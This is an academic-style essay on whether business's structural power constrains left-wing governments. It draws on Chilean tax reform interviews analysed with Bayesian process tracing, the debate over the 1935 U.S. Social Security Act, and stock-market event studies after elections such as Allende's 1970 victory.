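When the Socialist François Mitterrand won the French presidency in May 1981, share prices fell by about a third within the month, so investors were alarmed. Yet Daniele Girardi's 2024 study, as described by Fiorio and colleagues, found no negative effect on total private business investment, which moved in line with investment in other industrial countries from 1981 to 1983. The comparison matters because investment was weak in many countries in the early 1980s. The result counts against any general rule that investors withhold investment when the Left wins, but it is a weaker test of Przeworski and Wallerstein's second result. The new government began carrying out its programme within weeks, so there was only a short wait between the election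 and the new policies. Much of the programme also concerned wages, benefits and nationalisation rather than a deductible profits tax.

Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani tried to avoid the problem of unknown alternatives by looking at long-run outcomes. They reasoned that if the strong thesis is right, labour's share of income should stay close to a fixed level. A rise should cut profits, then investment and employment, until unemployment pushes wages back down. *Class, power and the structural dependence thesis* (2021), their first study, covered Britain from 1892 to 2018. It found some evidence of this squeeze in the short run, but far more long-run variation in income shares than the thesis allows.

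Their American study covers 1948 to 2022 and separates the pay of ordinary employees from that of managers and supervisors, whose rising salaries would otherwise hide a fall in ordinary employees' share. They found nine short cycles of the expected kind, two that ran in the opposite direction, and two periods with no cycle. But the cycles did not centre on a stable level, because the trend in ordinary employees' share of income peaked at 60.2 percent in 1959 and then fell to about 40 percent. Over the long run, this trend moved with the proportion of workers in unions.

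Fiorio and colleagues take this as evidence that the balance of power between workers and employers affects the distribution of income, though they acknowledge that their statistics cannot establish causes. The data undermine the idea of one fixed division, but they are much less informative about a ceiling on labour's share. The thesis is chiefly about what happens when labour tries to take more, and for most of these 75 years American workers were getting less. A fall from 60 percent to 40 does not show whether a government could have raised the share to 70.

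The three economists also noticed that a stable share could have meant either that unions and left-wing parties kept trying to redistribute income and investors kept undoing their work, or that nobody tried because everybody thought it futile. Belief in the thesis has certainly influenced politicians. Mark Wickham-Jones, whom the economists cite, found that the British Labour Party explicitly based its policy programmes on such a belief in the 1990s and 2000s. Whether or not the belief was correct, it shaped what Labour offered voters. Wickham-Jones found this by studying how the party made its policies rather than by looking for a fall in investment.

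## Tax reforms considered and abandoned in Chile

Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, investigated how politicians made Chilean tax policy, much as Wickham-Jones did for the Labour Party's programmes. She found tax increases that ministers discussed but abandoned before sending Congress a bill, which a statistical study like Swank's would miss.

Chile suits this kind of research. After General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship ended in 1990, a centre-left coalition called the Concertación governed for twenty years. It needed money for social programmes, and value-added tax was already broad and fairly high, so higher taxes on companies and the rich were the obvious next step. Only the president's government can propose tax laws in Chile, and members of Congress can accept or reject each measure but cannot rewrite it. The Finance Ministry is therefore the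 first place to look for abandoned tax plans.

*The Political Economy of Progressive Tax Reform in Chile*, Fairfield's 2014 chapter for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes how the ministry chose what to propose. Officials often sounded out legislators and business leaders first. They discarded an option if it lacked support in Congress or would provoke strong opposition from organised business. During the 1990s the two right-wing parties, with help from senators whom Pinochet had appointed, could block any bill in the Senate. A single confederation lobbied for business, which had close ties to the right, especially to the Independent Democratic Union (UDI).

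These consultations make abandoned plans easier to find in Chile than in Gary, because people remember conversations. They also mean that some of what Fairfield found is ordinary lobbying, since a minister doesn't have to guess whether a business leader will fight a tax when the leader has already said so.

### How far each option got

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman 2017) describes Fairfield's sources. She conducted 216 interviews in Chile, searched newspaper and congressional archives, and sat in on congressional proceedings. Finance Ministry officials told her a good deal about discussions that never entered the public record.

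With evidence like this, a researcher can sort tax options into four groups: never considered, considered and dropped, proposed and blocked, and enacted. Bills, votes and laws show whether an option belongs in either of the last two. To show that officials considered an option and dropped it, the researcher needs a participant who remembers the discussion or a document that mentions it, and some evidence of why they dropped it. The label "never considered" is always provisional, because it means only that nobody has mentioned the option so far.

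| Option | How far it got | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Various income tax increases, 1990s | Considered and dropped | Fairfield's account of how the ministry screened proposals |
| Abolishing a tax subsidy for shareholders | Considered and dropped in 1990, 1995, 1998 and 2001; enacted in 2005 | Interviews with officials; Senate records from 1995 and 1998 |
| Raising corporate tax from 15 to 17 percent | Enacted in 2001, alongside cuts in personal tax | The law, Senate debates and interviews |
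| Some stronger measures against tax evasion | Considered and dropped before 2010; proposed in 2014 | Fairfield's account; the 2014 bill |
| Taxing all owners on profits they leave in the firm | Proposed in 2014 and blocked; the government made it optional | The original and amended bills |

The best documented case is article 57 bis, a shareholder subsidy that dated from the dictatorship. Just 0.5 percent of adults received 72 percent of the benefit. Concertación governments discussed abolishing it at least four times and gave up each time because the right resisted, although a 1998 reform closed it to new claimants. After 2001, President Ricardo Lagos's officials tried and failed several times to reach an agreement with business.

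During the 2005 presidential campaign, the UDI's candidate, Joaquín Lavín, blamed the Concertación for Chile's inequality. Lagos publicly challenged him to help repeal 57 bis. Lavín accepted, his allies in Congress followed, and the repeal of the subsidy passed almost unanimously in less than a month. For fifteen years, governments had thought the reform impossible and kept it off the agenda because of the reactions they anticipated. It passed because the right now expected voters to punish it for refusing.

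The 2001 rise in corporate tax illustrates a weakness of the four groups. Lagos's government cut the top rate of personal tax from 45 to 40 percent to make the bill acceptable, and the Finance Ministry calculated that the whole package would raise no extra revenue. Lagos called the cuts a "candy" for business and the right, but the UDI still voted against the corporate tax rise. The reform counts as enacted if the option is defined as "a higher corporate tax", but the government had given up on "a higher corporate tax that brings in more money" before the bill was written. A researcher who defines options loosely will therefore find less constraint than one who defines them precisely.

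In 1993 the government made an earlier corporate tax rise permanent by offering cuts in personal tax and informally promising not to raise direct taxes for four years. If ministers proposed no direct tax rises in that period because of the promise, the gap in the record reflects a bargain they were keeping rather than a guess about how business would react.

### The 2014 reform

In 2011 and 2012, Chilean students held mass protests for education reform and demanded that the government pay for it with progressive taxes. President Sebastián Piñera, a right-wing billionaire, had raised the corporate tax rate to 20 percent after the 2010 earthquake and promised that the increase would be temporary. Under pressure from the students, he made it permanent. In the 2013 election campaign, opposition candidates proposed tax plans far more radical than anything the Concertación had tried. Michelle Bachelet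 won with a plan to raise an extra 3 percent of GDP, mostly from the rich.

At the time, Chilean companies paid corporate tax when they earned a profit, and their owners paid personal income tax when they withdrew it, with a credit for the tax the company had already paid. Profits kept in the company were subject only to corporate tax. This rule was meant to encourage investment, rather like the deductible profits tax in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model. But according to Fairfield, it did little to encourage productive investment and led to a lot of tax avoidance, because owners found ways to spend profits without declaring them, such as registering a recreational vehicle in the company's name.

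Bachelet proposed to raise corporate tax to 25 percent and to tax owners on all profits, whether or not they withdrew them. Her coalition held 21 Senate seats to the right's 17, and the lower house passed the bill quickly in May 2014. But in the Senate the government gave way on the central measure, the tax on profits that owners had not withdrawn. It let companies choose a different system with a corporate tax of 27 percent. Under that system, owners paid personal tax only when they withdrew profits, but got credit for just 65 percent of the corporate tax.

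The effect is easiest to see for a profit of 100 and an owner whose personal tax rate is 35 percent.

| System | Tax if the profit stays in the company | Tax if the owner withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 20 | 35 |
| Bachelet's original bill | 35 | 35 |
| The alternative added in the Senate | 27 | 44.45 |

In the last row, the company pays 27 and the owner gets a credit of 17.55, so withdrawing the profit costs another 17.45. The owner pays more than before the reform in both columns. The original bill would have removed any tax advantage from leaving profits in the company, but the compromise restored it. Business did not get its way on rates, but it cared more about keeping this deferral.

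When the Senate began its debate, Finance Minister Alberto Arenas presented evidence that investment in fixed assets did not depend on how much profit companies retained, but by mid-July he acknowledged that the continuing debate was adding to uncertainty among investors. His acknowledgment is close to Przeworski and Wallerstein's point that a tax can discourage investment before it takes effect. Press reports suggested that worries about growth and investment had led Bachelet to order a broad agreement.

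She had other reasons to compromise. Business associations campaigned hard against the bill, and three former Concertación finance ministers were among those who publicly worried about its effect on investment. In June the Central Bank forecast growth of only 3 percent for the year, compared with the government's original forecast of 4.9 percent. Support for the reform in one series of polls fell from 52 percent in April to 33 percent at the end of June. By early July the ministry reportedly knew that it could not rely on the Christian Democrats in its own coalition, so it no longer had a majority for the central measure.

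Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, argues that the student protests ended business's veto over tax policy, but that the lack of protests in favour of the bill while Congress debated it let business win large concessions. She attributes those concessions largely to structural power. By contrast, in *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America* (2015), she rates business's structural power over Chilean corporate tax during the Lagos years as weak and its instrumental power as strong. Ministers then mostly feared losing votes in the Senate and a fight with business, rather than a fall in investment.

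The same book compares Chile with its neighbours Argentina and Bolivia. Argentine business was more divided and had no strong party of its own in Congress. Governments there passed larger tax increases, although finance and agriculture could sometimes protect themselves. Bolivia's economic elites were stronger than Argentina's but weaker than Chile's, and popular protest offset much of their power. The comparison supports Fairfield's view that Chile's reforms were small partly because business was well organised, though the three countries differ in many other ways.

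### Chilean taxes since 2014

In 2020, during Piñera's second term, Congress abolished the system of taxing owners on undistributed profits for larger companies, which left them with the alternative the Senate had added. Gabriel Boric, one of the former student leaders, became president in 2022 and proposed another large reform, including a wealth tax. The Chamber of Deputies narrowly rejected the reform in March 2023. Boric's government later won a new mining royalty and, in 2024, a law against tax evasion, but not a wealth tax. José Antonio Kast, a right-wing politician who campaigned on cutting corporate tax, succeeded him in March 2026.

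Boric's reform is one of the options that governments proposed and Congress blocked. The vote is on record, but it is much harder to find out what his ministers left out of their later bills because of that defeat. His shift to fighting tax evasion, however, resembles a choice Lagos made in 2001, when he raised money mostly by pursuing evaders because the right found that awkward to oppose. Two right-wing senators told the press that they had abstained in committee because Lagos would otherwise have accused them of opposing the fight against evasion.

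### Process tracing with numbers

Fairfield relies on process tracing, which tests rival explanations of a single case against detailed evidence of how people made the decision. Even dramatic evidence supports one explanation over another only if it would be more likely to turn up were that explanation true.

Bayes' rule puts this into numbers. For two explanations, H₁ and H₂, and a piece of evidence E,

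posterior odds = prior odds × P(E if H₁ is true) / P(E if H₂ is true)

The prior odds are how much more probable H₁ seemed than H₂ before the evidence, and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to treat interview evidence as "this person said X" rather than as X itself. Researchers then have to ask how likely the person would be to say X if it were false.

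Fairfield and Charman applied the rule to the abolition of 57 bis in 2005 and asked why the right gave way. They compared four explanations. Lagos's challenge, during a close campaign about inequality, may have made the right worry about its candidate's chances. Chile's stable institutions may have encouraged the parties to cooperate. The right may have been following the typical voter's interests all along. Or its wealthy supporters may have stopped caring about the subsidy, because the stock of shares that qualified for it had been shrinking since 1998.

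Suppose that all four start with a probability of 25 percent, so the prior odds between Lagos's challenge and any rival are 1 to 1. Lagos told Fairfield that the subsidy "never would have been eliminated if I had not taken Lavín at his word", and a Finance Ministry official gave a similar account. Fairfield and Charman count the two statements as one piece of evidence, because a president and his ministry would have discussed the matter. They put the chance of hearing it at 60 percent if the challenge was decisive and at 6 percent under each of the other explanations. The likelihood ratio is 60/6, or 10, and the posterior odds are 10 to 1. The probability that the challenge was decisive rises from 25 percent to

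0.60 / (0.60 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.06) = 0.77

Lagos and his officials might have told this story to take credit, even if it was false. If they would have told a false story 30 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and the probability that the story is true rises to 40 percent. If they would have told it 60 percent of the time whether it was true or false, the interview provides no evidence about whether it is true.

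Statements from the losing side are more persuasive. A UDI deputy told Fairfield that the opposition had accepted something it would not usually accept, to avoid harming its presidential candidate. Fairfield and Charman estimated only a 5 percent chance of hearing such a frank admission if it was true, but a chance a thousand times smaller if the parties had simply been cooperating, because the deputy had no reason to invent an embarrassing story.

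Multiplying the likelihood ratios for all six pieces of evidence gives odds of about 300 billion to one in favour of Lagos's challenge over its closest rival, the typical-voter explanation. Interviews and newspaper articles cannot justify that much certainty. Fairfield and Charman admit that their numbers are partly arbitrary, and they tested the effect of making their lowest probabilities 50 times higher. Multiplying every figure below 1 percent for the typical-voter explanation by 50 still leaves odds of about 50,000 to one.

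The more serious problem is that the calculation assumes only one of the four explanations can be true. They acknowledge that Lagos's challenge and the declining value of the subsidy might both have been necessary, but the calculation cannot identify that combination because the list of explanations doesn't include it.

The method probably helps more by clarifying disagreements than by producing exact odds. It requires two people who disagree about Lagos's interview to say whether they disagree about his honesty or about what he could have known. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, Bennett (2022) argues that the Bayesian logic helps even researchers who prefer to use it informally.

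### Whether the officials' accounts can be trusted

The calculation explains why the right accepted the reform in 2005. The earlier decisions to drop the reform, which are the non-events of interest here, serve as evidence in that calculation. Concertación officials said they gave up because of the right, but they would also say this if their own coalition had been divided. Fairfield and Charman thought this explanation unlikely. People from different governments, and from the ministry, the tax agency and Congress, gave the same account. Several also admitted that internal disagreements had held up other taxes, so they had little reason to hide one here.

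That is a good answer for 57 bis, which had many witnesses, but a weaker one for an option that only two or three people discussed. Memory is also a problem, because Fairfield conducted many of these interviews in 2005 and 2006, some fifteen years after the first decision to drop the reform. The Senate records from 1995 and 1998 are valuable because nobody could have adjusted them later to fit the outcome. They confirm that politicians discussed the subsidy, but are less useful for establishing why ministers privately gave up.

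Officials may also have held back for reasons other than fear. Many Concertación leaders remembered the 1973 coup and wanted opposition votes for their reforms, because they thought reforms with broad support would last longer. The coalition's market-friendly wing may have disliked some of the taxes. A minister who says "we couldn't get it through" may mean any of these, so separating fear from sincere agreement requires other evidence.

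Interviews cannot recover options that nobody thought of, and officials who have seen several income tax plans abandoned may stop preparing new ones, so a count of abandoned options is a minimum. The radical proposals of 2013 partly show what had been missing, since Bachelet's bill included measures against evasion that earlier governments had considered but never dared to propose. But the protests also increased the need for revenue and changed what politicians wanted, so some of the 2013 proposals were not ideas that earlier governments had held back out of fear.

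The hardest problem is that business can create the expectations that officials later report. Fairfield notes that lobbying and media campaigns can make ministers who had expected no harm worry about investment, especially if business has good access to the press and to ministers. An official who sincerely says "we were afraid investment would fall" is then describing structural power that instrumental power helped to produce, and an interviewer who asks only what officials feared will miss the campaign's role.

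Arenas's change of tone in 2014 looks like an example because it followed weeks of warnings from business, but it also followed the Central Bank's lower growth forecast, which gave him a separate reason to worry. The warnings and the forecast came too close together for the timing to show which one he was responding to. He also may not have changed his mind. He needed a deal with the Senate and might well have mentioned uncertainty among investors whether or not he believed in it. By Fairfield and Charman's rule, his public statement is weak evidence of what he thought, and a private memo from June would be much stronger evidence.

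## The Social Security Act of 1935: fear of business or agreement with it

Bachrach and Baratz argue that obedience can have two causes. In their example, a sentry points his gun at an approaching man in uniform and orders him to halt. The man may halt because he fears the gun, or because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped for an unarmed one. A bystander could not tell which, but Bachrach and Baratz say the sentry has power over the man only if the man obeys because he fears a penalty.

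Historians have the same difficulty with the American Social Security Act of 1935. The Act set up national old-age insurance, funded by a payroll tax, and unemployment insurance run by the states. It also gave the states federal money for means-tested pensions and for families with dependent children. Most employers opposed the Act at the time, but many later accepted it. Scholars still disagree about whether its drafters defied business or wrote a law they expected business to like.

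### What the reformers expected from employers

Peter Swenson, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Capitalists against Markets* (2002) that Franklin Roosevelt's reformers designed the Act around the support they expected from some employers once it was law. Companies that already paid pensions had a reason to welcome it, because the tax would raise the costs of competitors that paid none. If Swenson is right, the reformers were acting on anticipated reactions, but they expected a reward rather than feared a punishment.

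Hacker and Pierson (2002) disagree in *Business Power and Social Policy*. In their account, business had great structural power when the states made social policy, because a firm can leave a state much more easily than the country. The Depression then weakened business's political allies and moved policymaking to Washington, and the Act passed over most employers' objections. Employers later supported it because they could not get rid of it.

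Both sides accept that most employers opposed the bill and that the pressure for reform came from elsewhere. Evidence that employers were hostile in 1935 therefore doesn't refute Swenson by itself, because his claim is about how reformers expected employers to react later.

There is little direct evidence of those expectations. Edwin Witte, the economist who directed the staff of the Committee on Economic Security, the cabinet committee that drafted the bill, warned that on unemployment insurance "the violent opposition of either group", meaning management or labour, "is likely to mean trouble hereafter". In the same statement he said Congress would very probably pass a measure "whether a single employer is for it or not". Hacker and Pierson stress the second remark as a sign of how weak business had become. But the two remarks are consistent, because employers who could not stop a bill might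 still cause trouble afterwards. The problem for Swenson is that Witte was equally worried about labour, and that avoiding violent opposition is a much less ambitious aim than designing a law to win support.

Swenson also cites J. Douglas Brown, who helped write the old-age insurance plan. According to Brown, support from the five employers on the committee's Advisory Council encouraged wavering committee members to go ahead. But they also had another reason. Francis Townsend, a California doctor, was leading a mass movement that demanded $200 a month for everyone over sixty, and means-tested pensions might have grown very fast under that kind of pressure. Witte's biographer, Theron Schlabach, concluded that the committee was won over by graphs showing how workers' own contributions would gradually make those pensions unnecessary.

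The most damaging evidence against Swenson's account concerns company pension plans. Witte recalled that the committee paid little attention to how existing plans would fit with the new insurance. If the reformers had been counting on companies with such plans, they would presumably have studied them. Outside the railways, which expected a separate federal scheme, the plans probably covered no more than 5 percent of the civilian workforce.

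*Capitalists and Social Security* (1991) had made the stronger claim that liberal capitalists were key leaders in formulating several of the Act's proposals. Hacker and Pierson tested for business influence by looking at what employers asked for. The five employers on the Advisory Council wanted workers to contribute to unemployment insurance and wanted a form of federal subsidy that might have allowed more control from Washington. The committee rejected both ideas. More than a hundred companies reportedly backed the Clark amendment, which would have exempted firms with their own pensions from old-age insurance. The Senate adopted it but gave way to Roosevelt and the House. These defeats are strong evidence against the idea that employers wrote the Act, but weaker evidence against Swenson, since a company could want its competitors taxed while hoping to escape the tax itself.

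Fear of a bad reaction did influence some details. Witte acknowledged that people close to the committee were anxious to calm business, which affected the timing of the proposals and led them to phase in the payroll taxes over three years. The committee made a larger adjustment for Congress, where southern Democrats held many senior positions. It left unemployment insurance to the states partly because it expected Congress to insist on that. Congress then removed farm and domestic workers from the social insurance programmes, excluding three-fifths of Black Americans. Hacker and Pierson see southern employers' interest in cheap labour behind many of these changes, so even in their account some employers had considerable influence in 1935.

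### Four tests

The sentry scene suggests four ways to separate strategic restraint from shared belief. Just as one could take away the gun and see whether the same man walks on, a researcher could ask whether a government's policy changes when the constraint loosens but the same people remain. The other tests are whether private and public statements differ, whether restraint varies with exposure to punishment, and whether anyone looks for ways around the constraint. In each case, a yes is evidence of strategic restraint.

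In the 1935 case, the tests apply to state officials, who may have held back from social reform for fear of employers, and to employers, who may have held back from attacking the Act for fear of voters.

In 1929 only six states had old-age pension laws, and about 1,000 people nationwide received a pension under them. Six years later the United States had national old-age insurance. A looser constraint on policy could explain this rapid change, but so could the change in who held office and the greater need for reform. After the 1932 election Roosevelt's Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the House by 311 to 116, and by 1933 a third of American workers had no job. The Depression may not have loosened the constraint much by itself, because politicians were desperate to revive what investment they could.

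Unemployment insurance offers a cleaner comparison, since state legislatures still had to pass the laws. Before 1935 only Wisconsin had a scheme in operation, and any state that acted alone imposed a cost on its firms that their rivals elsewhere did not pay. Two Wisconsin economists, Paul Raushenbush and Elizabeth Brandeis, devised the tax offset to solve this problem. Under the Act, the federal government taxed payrolls in every state, eventually at 3 percent, and let employers deduct their payments to a state scheme, up to 90 percent of the tax. Without the offset, an employer with a $100,000 payroll in a state whose scheme cost 2.7 percent of payroll would pay $2,700 more than a rival in a state with no scheme. With the offset, both would pay $3,000 in total.

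By the middle of 1937 every state had passed an unemployment insurance law, which fits the idea that legislators had been afraid of putting local firms at a disadvantage. But the tax offset also gave them a new incentive. If a state still refused, its employers' money would go to Washington while its unemployed got no insurance, so even a legislator who thought unemployment insurance was a mistake had a reason to vote for it.

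The same test gives a clearer result for the US Chamber of Commerce, which condemned the Act in May 1935 and then largely left it alone. After the Second World War, when it seemed to have a political opening, the Chamber proposed a minimum pension for all old people, including those who had paid nothing into the programme. But its aim was to contain a "dangerous and swelling stream" of spending, and the plan would also have abolished the programme's reserve fund. Martha Derthick, who wrote a history of the programme, took the timing as a sign that conservative groups had earlier kept quiet partly because the political climate was hostile.

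Private statements also suggest that employers were hiding their opposition. In public, business representatives tended to praise the idea of social security before attacking the details or asking for delay. L. C. Morrow of the National Publishers' Association presented an informal survey of twenty-four industries to the Senate, and said that industry favoured the bill's aims and would appreciate "very slow action". Swenson quotes this survey at length as evidence of wider support for the Act. But in October 1934, Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), had told a private group of prominent employers that he believed almost everyone on the Commerce Department's Business Advisory Council thought they should oppose unemployment insurance, yet they were inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in". He added that he would not want his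 words repeated.

Lund's remarks are the best single piece of evidence for accommodation, but he was describing other people's opinions. He was also urging his audience to take a harder line, which gave him a reason to say that the moderates secretly agreed with him. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak is a better witness. He sat on the Advisory Council and criticised the Chamber for fighting the Act, so he had little reason to understate business support. He thought that only about 5 percent of employers favoured anything like the Act. This was an impression rather than a count, but even if the true share was five times as high, three-quarters of employers were not in favour.

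Swenson (2018) has since objected that scholars treat the official positions of national organisations as the opinions of business in general, and that they are too quick to dismiss signs of support as camouflage. In *Misrepresented Interests*, a study of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people that Congress passed in 1965, he concludes that many large companies' support was "genuine, not strategic", and notes that nobody was then considering a worse alternative for them to fear. This is a good argument about 1965, but it is less helpful for 1935, when Townsend's followers were demanding something that employers would have liked far less than the Act.

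The best evidence for this test would be a full private archive. Swenson explains in *Health Care Business and Historiographical Exchange* (2019) that he could confidently say Swedish employers were content with the Social Democrats' reforms only because their confederation opened its archives to him. He read its confidential minutes, its letters and a former chief executive's diaries. A single private talk by Lund is much weaker evidence.

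States more exposed to punishment did show more restraint. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia passed minimum wage laws for women, but nearly all of these states had little industry. In the industrial Midwest and Northeast, only Massachusetts passed one, and its law relied on publicity rather than legal enforcement. States on the remote Pacific coast adopted, with little complaint, some measures that businesses further east fiercely opposed. States often exempted the industries most vulnerable to competitors elsewhere.

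The states were willing to increase some kinds of spending. Between 1902 and 1927, state and local governments increased their spending on schools and roads about ninefold, while the share of their budgets spent on public welfare fell from about 3 percent to 2 percent. Schools and roads made a state more attractive to business. Compensation for workplace accidents also spread quickly after 1910, and most employers wanted it because injury lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable.

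This pattern is hard to explain if legislators merely thought social reform was a bad idea, but it doesn't prove that they held back without being asked. Industrial states had more employers to lobby against a minimum wage, and most unions in the American Federation of Labor also opposed it there. The exempted industries also had the most reason to ask for exemptions. Exposure can therefore accompany instrumental power as well as structural power.

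In *Yes, and Comparative Analysis Too*, his rejoinder to Hacker and Pierson, Swenson (2004) describes Henry Axel Bueck, the head of Germany's most powerful industrial association. Bueck backed the social insurance laws of the 1880s even though he correctly predicted that they would not turn workers away from socialism, so he can hardly have supported them to pacify the workers. He may have had other strategic reasons, and his example is limited evidence about American employers fifty years later, but it is a reason not to assume that employers who support a welfare law do so out of fear.

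The strongest evidence of strategic restraint in the states is that reformers and officials looked for ways around the constraint. Reformers drafted model laws for many states to adopt, and states tried repeatedly to negotiate compacts binding them all to the same rules. The compacts were unlikely to succeed because each needed laws from many legislatures, and southern states hoped to attract investment by staying out. People who think a policy is bad do not usually go to this much trouble to make it safe to adopt. But the attempts show only that some reformers and officials were eager, not how many other legislators would have followed. An opponent of reform could also recommend waiting for a compact that he knew would never come.

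### When a constraint becomes a belief

A *Fortune* survey in 1939 found that only 17.3 percent of business executives wanted to repeal Social Security, although just 24.3 percent wanted to keep it as it was. Many employers had accepted a law they could not defeat, but some had changed their minds. Hacker and Pierson explain how company pensions contributed to this change. Suppose a firm promised each retired worker $100 a month, including Social Security. If Social Security paid $30, the firm owed $70. If Congress raised the benefit to $50, the firm owed only $50. A company that would have preferred no Act in 1935 might sincerely want a bigger programme by 1950. A researcher who interviewed its managers in 1950 could easily conclude that the reformers had correctly predicted their support.

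Politicians who avoid a tax for years because they fear investors may come to believe that the tax is bad policy, and younger colleagues may learn this from them as ordinary economics. Such a government resembles the soldier at the gate, who believes in obeying sentries because the army trained him to, perhaps by punishing him when he didn't.

Bachrach and Baratz's definition excludes this soldier because he and the sentry no longer want different things, but Lukes's third dimension, power over what people want, includes him. In Lukes's terms, the army's power over the soldier grew when he became willing to obey without the threat.

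All four tests would class this soldier as sharing the sentry's beliefs. He stops when the sentry is unarmed, gives the same reason in private, stops even when he is out of range and never looks for a gap in the fence. Lukes proposed watching how people behave in abnormal times, when the usual power over them weakens. He pointed to lower-caste Hindus who had converted to religions that promised them equality, which suggested that they had never fully accepted their place. His method is a version of the first test with a much longer wait. It works less well for politicians, because voters may replace them before they would have changed their minds.

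Colin Hay and Ben Rosamond raised a further difficulty in *Globalization, European Integration and the Discursive Construction of Economic Imperatives* (2002). A politician who says that globalisation leaves no choice may sincerely believe it, or he may want the reform anyway and find globalisation convenient to blame. If he does believe it, the belief can affect policy even if it is false, as with the mayor who feared her shopkeepers.

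A politician who uses globalisation as an excuse says that it stopped him from doing something he never wanted to do. He claims in public to be constrained but admits in private that he agrees, which reverses the usual difference between public and private statements. Some of the state commissions that blamed interstate competition for the delay in social reform may have included such people. Reformers could also plead necessity. Witte persuaded wavering senators to keep old-age insurance by warning that the alternative would be worse, rather than by praising the plan.

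The idea that a constraint can become a belief may be unfalsifiable. If officials are constrained when they fear investors, and also constrained, without knowing it, when they agree with them, then no interview, vote or diary could count against the claim. Swenson's similar complaint about camouflage is that scholars who treat employers' support for a welfare law as disguised opposition can never discover that employers liked it. Hacker and Pierson mostly avoid this problem because they have some private evidence from the time and accept that some employers later became genuine supporters.

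Anyone who claims that a constraint has become a belief needs to decide beforehand what would prove the claim wrong. If the claim is right, the belief should have been less common before the constraint existed and more common where governments were more exposed to it, and it should be likely to fade, perhaps over a generation, where the constraint ended. If politicians already believed that taxing capital was harmful before investors could easily move it, or if the belief is just as common where investors have little influence, the simpler explanation is that politicians were never constrained on this point. A defender could reply that textbooks or foreign advisers had brought the belief to places with little investor influence from more exposed ones, but would have to show that they did.

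## Stock and bond prices after 758 national elections

A minister who drops a tax for fear of investors is predicting how they would react. Economists can check such predictions by looking at share and bond prices when a left-wing party wins an election, because investors who expect lower profits will immediately pay less for shares. This method, called an event study, estimates the effect of news from the change in asset prices around it. It doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but two of its weaknesses can make investors look much less hostile than they are.

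### The Santiago stock market in September 1970

On 4 September 1970, Salvador Allende, a socialist who had promised to nationalise much of the economy, won Chile's presidential election by 1.34 percentage points. In *Institution shocks and economic outcomes*, Girardi and Bowles (2018) used daily prices from the Santiago stock exchange to measure how investors reacted.

An event study starts with a window, the period in which prices can respond to the news. The shortest possible window here was 8 September, the first day of trading after the election. The researcher then estimates the expected return, the change in prices that would have occurred without the news. For their simplest estimate, Girardi and Bowles used the average daily change over the previous 250 trading days, a rise of about 0.1 percent. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Santiago's share index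 fell by 21.9 percent on 8 September, so the abnormal return was minus 22.0 percent.

To check that this was not an ordinary fluctuation, they repeated the calculation for every possible date in a period of 500 trading days before 1970. On 99 percent of those dates, the abnormal return was smaller than about 2.7 percent in either direction.

The size of the measured fall depends heavily on the choice of window. Only 32 of 167 listed firms had shares traded on the first day, because sellers struggled to find buyers. The index kept falling and had lost 48.6 percent by the end of the month. A one-day window misses more than half of that fall. A window of several weeks captures it but also includes reactions to other news, such as the growing certainty that Congress would confirm Allende as president.

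### Why expected news barely moves prices

Investors trade on the election result they expect before the vote takes place. If they think the left will probably win, share prices fall during the campaign, and an event study that starts on election day misses that part of the fall.

Suppose a share index will stand at 100 if the left loses and 85 if it wins, so the full effect of a left-wing victory is minus 15 percent. Before the election, the index should stand at the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities. If investors put the left's chances at 90 percent, the index is already at 86.5, and a victory takes it down by only 1.5 points. In general, as Girardi shows in *Online Appendix for Partisan shocks and financial markets*,

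observed change = full effect × (1 − π)

where π is the probability that investors gave the event beforehand.

| Investors' estimate of the left's chances | Index before the election | Change if the left wins | Change if the left loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 98.5 | −13.5 | +1.5 |
| 50 percent | 92.5 | −7.5 | +7.5 |
| 90 percent | 86.5 | −1.5 | +13.5 |

A researcher who knows π can recover the full effect by dividing the observed change by 1 − π. Girardi and Bowles estimated π for Allende's victory from surveys that had asked people in Santiago who they thought would win. They estimated that only 13.7 percent of people rich enough to save money and live in a good house expected Allende to win. Dividing the observed change of minus 48.6 percent by 0.863 gives a full effect of about minus 56 percent.

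They acknowledge that this estimate of π is crude. If every rich investor had thought Allende had a 30 percent chance, none would have named him as the likely winner, and the survey estimate of π would have been zero. With π at 30 percent, the full effect would be minus 69 percent. Both figures are enormous, so the uncertainty hardly matters here. It matters much more when the left is the favourite. If π is 90 percent, for example, the observed change is divided by 0.1, which multiplies any error in it by ten.

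Events in Argentina support the idea that investors react mainly to surprises. Carnahan and Saiegh (2021), in *Political shocks and asset prices*, studied 125 political events there between 1967 and 2020. Share prices became more volatile after coups, unexpected resignations and national elections, but not when a new president took office on a date known well in advance.

In *Price of a Surprise*, Arin, Elmassah and colleagues (2020) seem to contradict this. They found higher returns after right-wing victories in 24 democracies between 1972 and 2018, even when investors could anticipate them. But they calculated returns by subtracting the three-month government bond yield from the daily change in share prices, and their estimates start from a baseline of about minus 4 percent a day. That is far too low for a typical day after an election, which suggests they subtracted an annual interest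 rate from a daily return. If so, the result may partly reflect right-wing parties winning more often when interest rates were low.

### Using betting odds

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, offer a better measure of π than surveys. A contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins and trades at 60 cents implies a 60 percent chance of victory. In *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011) matched these prices to movements in American share prices on the night of the 2004 election between George W. Bush and John Kerry.

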